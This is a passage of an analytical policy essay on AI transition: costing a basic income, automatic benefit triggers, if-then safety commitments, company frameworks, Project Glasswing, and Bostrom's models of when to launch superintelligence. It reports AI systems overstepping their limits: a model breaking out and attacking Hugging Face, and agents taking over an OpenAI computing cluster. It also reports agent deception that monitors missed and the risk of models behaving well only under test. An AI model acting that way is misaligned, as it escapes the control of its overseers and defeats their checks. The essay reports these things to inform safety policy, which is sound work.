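A rough calculation for the United States needs only a few assumptions:

- 270 million adults each receive $1,000 a month, whatever their income;
- the economy produces $32 trillion a year, and the federal government collects 17% of it in taxes;
- the payment does not replace any other benefit or change how much people work.

Giving each of 270 million adults $12,000 a year, about a fifth of a typical full-time wage, would cost $3.24 trillion annually, or about 10% of GDP. Federal taxes would have to rise by almost 60% to cover this. Many people would pay much of the money back in higher taxes, so the burden on households as a whole would be smaller than the full cost, but tax rates would still have to be that high.

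Supporting only the unemployed is far cheaper than a basic income. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million people would be out of work, and paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $204 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP. So it makes sense to keep a basic income in case so many people lose work that paying only the unemployed would save little.

Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for sharing AI's benefits. The same assumptions show how fast it would have to be. If the government spent all its additional revenue on a basic income that rose only with prices, the number of years until it could afford the full payment would be

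n = ln((τ₀ + c) / τ₁) / ln(1 + g)

Here c is the cost as a share of today's GDP (10%), τ₀ is the share of GDP now collected in tax (17%), τ₁ is the share collected later and g is the annual growth rate. τ₁ could well be lower than τ₀. Anthropic points out that the United States taxes income from work much more heavily than income from capital, so the government would collect less of each dollar if AI moved income from wages to profits.

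| Annual growth | Years, if tax stays at 17% of GDP | Years, if it falls to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 | 30 |
| 4.3% (the rate in the third quarter of 2026) | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 5 | 6 |

Growth could therefore pay for a basic income within a few years, but only if it was faster than any large rich economy has sustained. Even then, someone who lost a job in the first year would need help before the money arrived. The government could borrow until then, but it already owes about $40 trillion, and lenders would have to believe the growth would last.

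### Would workers still have the power to demand help?

When support for ordinary job loss comes late, a government can largely repair the harm caused by the delay. The case for putting safety nets first is much stronger if governments and employers might later have no reason to provide them. Two works from 2025 argue that this could happen.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, while one funded by oil can neglect them, as several oil-rich states do. If AI does most of the work, the people who control it will get their income without needing anyone else's labour, and strikes will not reduce it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone behaves badly. It argues that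 economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, competition alone could push institutions towards serving other ends. Companies could also use their profits from AI to influence laws that might otherwise have restrained them.

History gives this argument some support. Bismarck created social insurance because he feared organised workers, and a chancellor with automated factories and an automated army would have had less to fear. The oil states also suggest that the order matters. Norway, which already had free elections and strong unions when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, shares the proceeds widely, while many countries that found oil before they had such institutions do not.

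But people can win benefits without being needed at work. Pensioners receive a large part of most welfare budgets because they vote. While American workers' share of income fell in the decades after 1960, Congress created public health insurance for old and poor people, food stamps, and tax credits for low-paid workers. Employers still needed workers as a group then, so these laws do not show what would happen if that ended. They do suggest that votes could protect people as long as elections decide who governs.

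If Drago and Laine are right, passing a benefit early would not be enough, because a later government that no longer needed workers could cancel it. Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend by about half in 2016 to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The bargaining-power argument is therefore a stronger case for measures that are hard to reverse, such as shares held in people's own names or rights written into a constitution. It is also less urgent while workers are still needed, and a 4.0% unemployment rate suggests that they are.

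### Countries that AI does not make richer

Growth can pay for support only in countries where it produces income that the government can tax. In the Philippines, close to two million people work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs, mostly for foreign companies. If an American bank replaced a Manila call centre with AI, the bank would keep part of the saving and pay the rest to an AI company, probably also American. The Philippine government would lose the workers' taxes just as it had to start supporting them.

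A country can tax AI services that its own residents buy, but in this case the buyer is abroad. Taxes aimed at foreign technology companies also invite retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Many of these countries have little to build on. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, and advises governments to invest now in identity records, payment systems and tax collection. Togo, a poor country, used such systems to launch a cash payment scheme in about ten days in April 2020. It identified informal workers through its voter register and paid them by mobile phone. The payments were only about $20 a month because Togo had little money to distribute.

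Better payment systems would not solve that problem, because someone would still have to send money across borders, and neither company's plan contains a mechanism for it. A slower transition might be worth more to these countries than to the United States, since they could lose jobs just as fast without collecting the profits.

### Reasons to wait

Nobody knows whether the job losses will be temporary or permanent, and measures that help in one case could do harm in the other. Wage insurance and retention credits, for example, tie people's income more closely to having a job, which would be a mistake if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Anthropic admits that its own proposals have this problem and expects to phase some of them out if the losses prove permanent.

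Even well-informed people change their minds about how likely AI is to cause lasting job loss. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people may expand the remaining 10% until it fills their time. A month later he wrote that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

Early cash payments could also be wasteful. Consumer prices rose by 3.7% in the year to autumn 2026, faster than wages, and few people were out of work. A large basic income introduced in those conditions, without matching taxes, would have pushed prices up further, and some people would have worked a little less while employers still wanted them. A badly designed programme also soon has recipients who will vote to keep it.

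These objections apply to paying people now, but they hardly apply to repairing the systems that would pay them later. A modern benefits computer system is as useful in a short recession as in a permanent decline of work, and it discourages nobody from taking a job. Tawil (2026) similarly argues in *The AI Labor Debate*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing whether AI will destroy jobs, reshape them or create new ones.

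### Benefits that start automatically

A trigger lets legislators agree on support before they know whether anyone will need it. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed one in 2019. The government would send out payments when the average unemployment rate over three months rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year:

U(now) − U(lowest in past 12 months) ≥ 0.5

A policy that starts payments automatically when unemployment rises quickly would need no new vote if AI caused the rise. An ordinary recession would also start the payments, but the policy costs almost nothing while unemployment is steady.

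Since 1970, the United States has had a trigger, the Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. But the programme also requires the rate to be well above its level in one of the previous two years. If AI raised unemployment from 5% to 10% and it stayed there, the rate would fail this test after about two years, and the extra benefits would stop even though unemployment had not fallen. Payments would stop even sooner if legislators used Sahm's rule to decide when to end them. Congress could avoid this by starting support when unemployment rises and ending it only when unemployment falls below a fixed level.

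The unemployment rate can also mislead. Sahm's threshold was crossed in July 2024, largely because more people had started looking for work, and no recession followed. The rate could now make the labour market look healthier than it is. The American labour force shrank by about a million people in the year to November 2026. If all of them had counted as unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6% instead of 4.0%. Many had probably retired or left the country, but a trigger based on unemployment alone would not distinguish them from people who gave up looking for work.

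Safety nets can miss young people in two ways. Those who settle for worse jobs do not raise the unemployment rate, and those who find no job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance because they have no record of earnings. The monthly payments Anthropic proposes for people who cannot find a first job would help, but only once unemployment had reached about 10%. A better trigger would also depend on the share of each age group in work, and it could start help for new workers separately. Workers' share of national income is worth tracking, as Anthropic suggests, but it would make a poor trigger because it was falling for decades before AI.

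An automatic trigger for emergency payments also needs a system to deliver them. Congress could pass a trigger in 2027 and send the money through the tax system, which might reach most people within weeks of a sharp rise in unemployment. But paying every adult $1,000 a month for six months would cost about $1.6 trillion, while paying only the unemployed, at an unemployment rate of 10%, would cost about $100 billion. State systems that could find unemployed people quickly and pay them correctly would therefore save up to $1.5 trillion in a single emergency. Given those savings and the years states need to build them, these systems have the strongest case of any part of the safety net for coming first.

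## Which safeguards should precede which capabilities?

Requiring every safeguard before transformative AI would give states' benefits systems the same deadline as security against theft, although large layoffs may come years after a thief could first copy a model. It is more practical to match each safeguard to the capability that makes it necessary:

| Capability | Harm | What should come first | Deadline | Can people repair the harm? |
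|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping an amateur make a biological weapon | An epidemic that kills many people | Filters that are hard to evade | Release | Not the deaths, but society would probably recover |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws unaided | Theft, and failures in hospitals or power grids | Sealed test environments and monitoring, then time for defenders to fix flaws | Testing for the environments, release for the fixes | Mostly |
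| Any dangerous ability, if someone steals the model's weights | Criminals or hostile states use the model without restrictions | Security that matches the likely thief | End of training | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Automating AI research | Hidden flaws pass from one model to the next, or progress becomes too fast for any response | Staff who understand how the company trains and tests its models, and monitoring of its computing power | Handing most research to AI | Perhaps not |
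| Replacing workers in many occupations | Lost income | Benefits systems that can pay quickly | Large layoffs | Largely, while workers keep their political power |
| Superintelligence | Permanent loss of human control | Alignment that works the first time, and governments able to stop development | Start of training | No |

Protecting a model's weights from theft comes before the other technical safeguards because they depend on it. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. A developer can filter out requests for help with a biological weapon only on computers it controls, so a thief could run the model without those filters and train it to stop refusing.

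The security a model needs depends on who might want it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. It has another for a model that could replace any of the few hundred experts able to develop a new one. Well-funded teams would want the second kind of model, so Anthropic thinks it would probably need about level 4 security on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Level 5 is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, but RAND considers it "currently not possible", as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing an earlier version of the policy.

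### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment turns one of these pairs into a rule with four parts:

1. a capability threshold, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help;
2. a test of whether a model has reached the threshold;
3. a safeguard that the developer must have if it has;
4. a halt to training, internal use or release if the safeguard is missing.

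OpenAI applied such a rule in August 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability for Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The process took less than four weeks.

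OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was dangerous. That is the safer way to use an uncertain test, because a false alarm wastes a few weeks of work, while missing a real danger leaves a hazardous model without safeguards.

OpenAI underestimated the abilities of the model that broke out and attacked Hugging Face, and so was not monitoring it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards it already had on its public products would have prevented the attack, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company had reduced those safeguards to test the models' full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A rule that required safeguards only at release would therefore not have prevented the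 attack.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Constantin reports that the monitoring takes about 20% more computing power and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That is a substantial increase, and agents that work several times faster than people can do a lot in half an hour.

Developers also need enough warning to prepare a safeguard. Suppose the effective computing power behind the leading models grows by a factor of r each year, and a safeguard takes L years to build. The developer has to start when its models are still below the threshold by a factor of

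B = r^L

At the tenfold annual growth that Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024, a safeguard that takes six months needs about a threefold margin. Anthropic's early policy aimed for a sixfold margin, which would give about nine months' warning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Two years would require a hundredfold margin. Anthropic dropped the sixfold target in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

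The tests may not give a clear answer. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that a model could help someone through the laboratory work. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

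### How the company frameworks differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of this general kind:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | September 2025 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
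| When the company checks its safeguards | In a risk report every three to six months, with extra reports on much more capable models | Before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | Before release, and before large-scale internal use of models that can automate AI research |
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals | OpenAI does not release the model | An internal review body should refuse to approve release |

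Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability, although the company has no threshold for hacking and its policy did not require the restriction.

All three companies take competition into account. When OpenAI published its framework, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has warned that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

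Automated research is the hardest threshold to define. Anthropic would consider a model to have reached it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the speed of AI progress if automation plausibly caused it and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. If added hardware and better methods normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by 81.

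METR's October estimate of a twofold speedup at Anthropic falls almost exactly on this threshold, and its range extends to both sides, so a company could reasonably argue either that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledges in its policy that the start of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

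OpenAI has begun to tie safeguards to stages of development as well as to capabilities. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on a leading model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This approach relies less on predicting exactly what a model can do, because the company contains every leading model during research.

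OpenAI has also proposed shared rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing the check.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

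Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated its public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on 24 February 2026.

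Anthropic's main reason, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that its tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to build alone. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision also reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

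Anthropic had not yet had to pause under the old rule, but the rule was becoming harder to satisfy. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that reaching the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The company openly chose to rewrite its policy before it reached the higher levels.

In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with models that capable have strong protections, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. It clarified in April that it can also pause whenever it thinks it should.

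A delay that ends with the company's lead may be too short to be useful. A three-month lead, for example, would not have given Anthropic enough time to correct Mythos 5. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level. A similar tie between models that could automate AI research would not have triggered this promise.

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when a company goes back on its promises, even for a strong reason, people who relied on its old policy have less reason to rely on the new one. GovAI worries that rivals may weaken their own commitments in response, but would still rather a company be honest about its constraints.

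Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for a long halt to training while its rivals race ahead, and weaker for short delays and restricted releases, which a company can often sustain. Anthropic reports that it met its safeguards against amateur bioweapons at a reasonable cost. If-then commitments by a single company may therefore work for cheap safeguards but fail for the expensive ones that the most dangerous capabilities are likely to need.

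### Project Glasswing

Six weeks after dropping the commitment, Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it judged the model too good at hacking to release safely. In April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model that could exploit them.

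Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws, including one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed it before Anthropic announced the project, but by then maintainers across all the affected programs had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the model had identified. Mozilla employs a security team and can update most users' browsers automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small program would find it much harder to respond that quickly.

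The length of the head start depends on what counts as the end of it:

- Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, about two months later. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the head start continued for as long as attackers could not get around them.
- OpenAI released its first model with a Critical rating for hacking in September, about five months later, and also restricted its most powerful hacking tools.
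- Epoch AI, in its June 2026 review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On that trend, other models would have caught up around November.

These differences matter because repairing flaws takes time. If maintainers could repair 500 a week, they would need 20 weeks to repair 10,000. A nine-week head start would leave 5,500 unrepaired, while a seven-month one would be long enough to repair them all. In practice, maintainers would start with the worst flaws, but the model would keep finding new ones.

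In its review, Epoch AI found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, but could not tell whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding them. If older public models could already find many of the same flaws, defenders had less need of the special access Glasswing gave them, and attackers could have found the flaws too. Holding the model back would still have denied attackers a powerful tool for exploiting them. Working exploits also help defenders by showing them which flaws to fix first.

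On this evidence, Glasswing was a useful delay, but it did not put the safeguard fully in place before the capability spread. It would have been more effective if organisations could have installed fixes faster, and governments and software companies can work on that without waiting for the next model.

Restricting access also hinders defenders outside the programme. Axios reported that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate security work. OpenAI believes AI currently gives defenders an advantage that may be brief. If so, a developer that shares its tools with too few defenders wastes part of that time. But each new user makes misuse or theft more likely.

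### Safeguards before AI automates its own research

Clymer and colleagues propose a minimum set of safeguards for automated AI research. They developed it at a two-day workshop with 20 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and their paper has authors at leading Chinese universities as well as Western organisations. They recommend two safeguards by the time AI agents do most of a developer's internal research and engineering:

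- The developer's staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe.
- The developer should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

Two more should be ready by the time AI agents can rapidly produce catastrophic capabilities, perhaps within a year, with little human help and limited computing power:

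- The developer should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge.
- Its security should stop both human thieves and AI systems from copying its most important software.

They count AI agents as doing "most research" if a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Suppose AI multiplies each employee's output by m, and total output is proportional to the number of employees. Giving up AI would leave 1/m of the output, while the layoffs would leave half, so the company crosses the threshold when m exceeds 2. In March, the median estimate of m among Anthropic's research staff was 4, and the true figure could have been well below that and still exceeded 2.

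Anthropic may therefore have crossed this threshold by the spring, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the safeguards were late. In July, OpenAI's agents took over one of its computing clusters, the kind of misuse that Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to be able to detect. OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory only after that. It was able to add this safeguard late, but if agents had built a hidden flaw into the next model, the flaw might have been much harder to find.

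Keeping people's understanding up to date could be harder still. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for problems. Clymer and colleagues warn developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. Developers may have little choice but to rely on AI once agents produce more work than people can read. But the model that METR's investigators used at OpenAI did not always make an agent's deception clear.

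Security against theft probably has to start earliest, because Clymer and colleagues expect defence against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. A developer that expects to automate its research in 2027 would have to begin before then. But Clymer and colleagues don't propose a halt for developers that miss these deadlines, and they describe their thresholds as a way to communicate, not as triggers for action. A government would have to add a test and a penalty to turn the thresholds into an if-then rule.

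### What can wait until AI can help?

Society can build some safeguards with AI's help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the usual speed, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. They expect a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions on issues including new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorships and the treatment of digital minds.

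It is reasonable to leave a problem until later if advanced AI will be able to help solve it in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is not always possible. On their reasoning, people should work on a problem now in any of these cases:

- The problem will arrive before AI that is capable and trustworthy enough to help with it.
- The solution needs time that AI cannot save, for example to build an institution.
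- The opportunity to solve it will close early.

An agreement to share something can be harder to reach once people know who will benefit. In January 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that bars any country from claiming the Moon, before either knew who would land there first. An agreement to share the power or wealth that AI creates might similarly be easier to reach before anyone has won most of it.

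A simple calculation shows why time that AI cannot save matters so much. Suppose a task would take W years without AI, of which L years are for steps that AI cannot speed up, and AI does the rest s times as fast. The task then takes

T = L + (W − L)/s

Two hypothetical tasks would each take three years without AI and are due by January 2030, and AI that works ten times as fast arrives in January 2029. The first task, building a new benefits system, includes two years of legislation, purchasing and staff training that AI cannot shorten. If it began when the AI arrived, it would take 2.1 years and finish in early 2031, a year late. Starting in January 2027 would finish it on time even without AI. The second task, a research problem, includes only three months of experiments that AI cannot shorten. It would take about six months with AI, so it could wait until 2029.

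The same test separates the parts of each safeguard that must come early from those that can wait. AI may be able to design a vaccine for a new germ quickly, but factories to make it and checks on orders for dangerous DNA have to exist beforehand. Governments can decide the size of a permanent basic income later, when they will know more about job losses and AI may help them compare taxes, but they need to set up the payment systems in advance. If workers might lose their bargaining power, laws that protect their share of the wealth also need to come early. A power to halt dangerous training has to exist before the training starts, however good AI becomes at drafting laws.

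Alignment is the hardest safeguard to divide into stages. Developers may have to leave much of the work on superintelligence to AI, but only once they have good evidence that the AI is honest. Governments that expect AI to help with vaccines, taxes or laws need the same evidence, since one misaligned model could give bad advice on all of them.

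## How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting for evidence that an AI is honest does harm, partly because people die whom the AI might have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and the effects of ageing. If a safe superintelligence could cure most of these conditions, a year's delay might lead to tens of millions of deaths that it would have prevented. Treatments would take years to reach everyone, but that wouldn't reduce the number of deaths caused by the delay, because every stage of the process would happen a year later. The number would be lower if weaker AI or ordinary medical research would have found the same cures.

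Delay gives researchers more time to make a superintelligence safe before anyone launches it. How long to wait depends on how much safer each extra year makes the launch, and on what else could go wrong in the meantime.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as people stay in a vulnerable situation. A step risk is taken once, when people make a particular advance, such as launching the first superintelligence. Waiting can reduce the step risk if researchers use the time well, but the state risks keep accumulating in the meantime.

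Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese put the combined existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. He guessed that a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from superintelligence by about 1 percentage point, which is 300 times as much. If these three were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years.

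The risks from other new technologies shorten the time it is worth waiting. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe this century, or a little under 0.1% a year. An aligned superintelligence might prevent some of these catastrophes, so McAleese doubts that a delay of hundreds of years would be wise.

### A simple rule for waiting

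Suppose that a superintelligence launched today would cause a catastrophe with probability p₀, and that research reduces this risk at a constant rate r a year. Meanwhile, a background hazard m threatens whatever one hopes to preserve. If life before the launch has no weight, the aim is simply to get through the launch safely. The chance of doing so after waiting t years is

P(success) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

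If p is the launch risk that remains, waiting a little longer reduces it by rp a year. The cost is m(1 − p) a year, because the background hazard only matters in cases where the launch would have gone well. The two are equal when

p = m / (m + r)

The rule is to wait until the launch risk has fallen to this level, and to launch at once if it is already lower.

If the launch risk is 30% today and r = 0.2, the risk falls by about 18% each year. With m set to ordinary mortality, 0.025 a year, waiting at first removes 6 percentage points of launch risk a year and loses 1.75 points to deaths during the wait. The best time to launch is after about five years, when the launch risk is 11% and the gain and loss from waiting are both 2.2 points a year. If m covers only extinction, at 0.001 a year, the best wait is about 20 years.

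| Background hazard | Research reduces risk quickly (r = 0.2) | Research reduces risk slowly (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mortality (m = 0.025) | Wait about 5 years | Launch at once |
| Extinction only (m = 0.001) | Wait about 20 years | Wait about 120 years |

Slow research has opposite effects in the two rows. Someone who cares only about people alive today has little reason to wait, because most of them would die before the launch became much safer, while someone who cares only about extinction can justify waiting more than a century.

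This simplified model treats the launch as a single event, assumes that people know p₀ and r, and keeps the background hazard constant forever. Damon Binder proposed a model of this kind in 2021. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from a similar one, gives some weight to life before the launch, and then relaxes several of the other assumptions.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

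Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing is not safe either, because the disease will eventually kill the patient.

His first calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the launch would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

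(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The launch passes this test at any risk below 97%. The cut-off is so high because it is based on superintelligence extending the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If superintelligence extended it to only 60 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

When people can also choose to wait, the best delay depends on today's risk and on how quickly research reduces it:

| Fall in launch risk each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
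|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years, and they are fairly stable when research is productive. At a 50% risk that halves every year, the table gives a wait of 3.9 years. Adding a preference for earlier benefits, a life twice as good after the launch and some aversion to risk keeps the wait between 3.2 and 3.9 years, and a life ten times as good lowers it only to 2.8. But when research removes only 1% of the same risk each year, the best wait varies widely with the assumptions. It is zero in the basic model, 29 years if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, and zero again if life after the launch would also be twice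 as good.

One of Bostrom's simplifications makes the waits too short. He spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is 0.75% a year (62 million deaths among about 8.2 billion people), because most people alive today will die decades from now. Using the actual rate in the simple rule, with a 30% launch risk and r = 0.2, raises the wait from five years to about ten and a half.

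The best date also varies by person. In the same example, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year would want to wait about two years, while a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance would want to wait about 22 years. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A policy that gave their interests extra weight would therefore set an earlier launch date.

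### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build a superintelligence, then pause briefly before putting it into full use. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

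In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the 25% period does, and the launch still carries a risk of about 20%. Under the model, it would be better for developers to reach the system sooner if they could, even though they would lose five years of earlier safety research.

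The burst of progress is an assumption, although experience in 2026 gives it some support. Anthropic and OpenAI learned a great deal from their most capable models within months. But some of this came from failures those models had already caused, and there might be no chance to learn from a superintelligence's failures.

Bostrom also considers a pause in which developers can test the system, and so need a policy for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, good results let developers launch two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk. The model assumes that the tests give limited but unbiased evidence. If a system recognised the tests and behaved well only during them, developers following the policy would launch too early.

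He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, exempt military projects, or never end. He therefore says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly considers how long and how well they live. He states this limit and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the statement a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that his paper makes attractive. Häggström also objects that the paper replaces what people want with an estimate of what would be good for them. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers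 should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and the paper does not discuss consent.

Readers raised similar objections when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

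Bostrom replied that he does not think this view is right overall, but that it might deserve some weight. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but caring less about future people does not mean ignoring them, and even modest concern for them changes the answer.

One commenter calculated how much longer the best wait becomes when future generations count, assuming a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait is eight months and gives people alive today an average of 1,120 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Under the simple rule, someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would wait about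 29 years, given a background risk of 0.1% a year.

Counting future generations does not always justify a very long delay, because AI can increase the background risk. If AI systems short of superintelligence made engineered pandemics much more likely and raised the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 1%, the 20-year wait in the first example would shrink to about nine years. A long pause is therefore safer if governments also restrict the dangerous systems that already exist.

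Other critics questioned whether superintelligence is the only alternative to today's death rates, since ordinary medical research, or AI that works only on medicine, might slow ageing without it. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait. Halving the 2.5% death rate in his model would extend the five-year wait to about eight years. So one way to reduce deaths during a delay is to expand the medical use of AI that people already know how to control.

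### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government could promise to limit the danger each month and to keep development from falling too far behind, rather than choose a single launch date. The second promise matters because a country's lead over its rivals may be short. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks whether a government could keep both promises.

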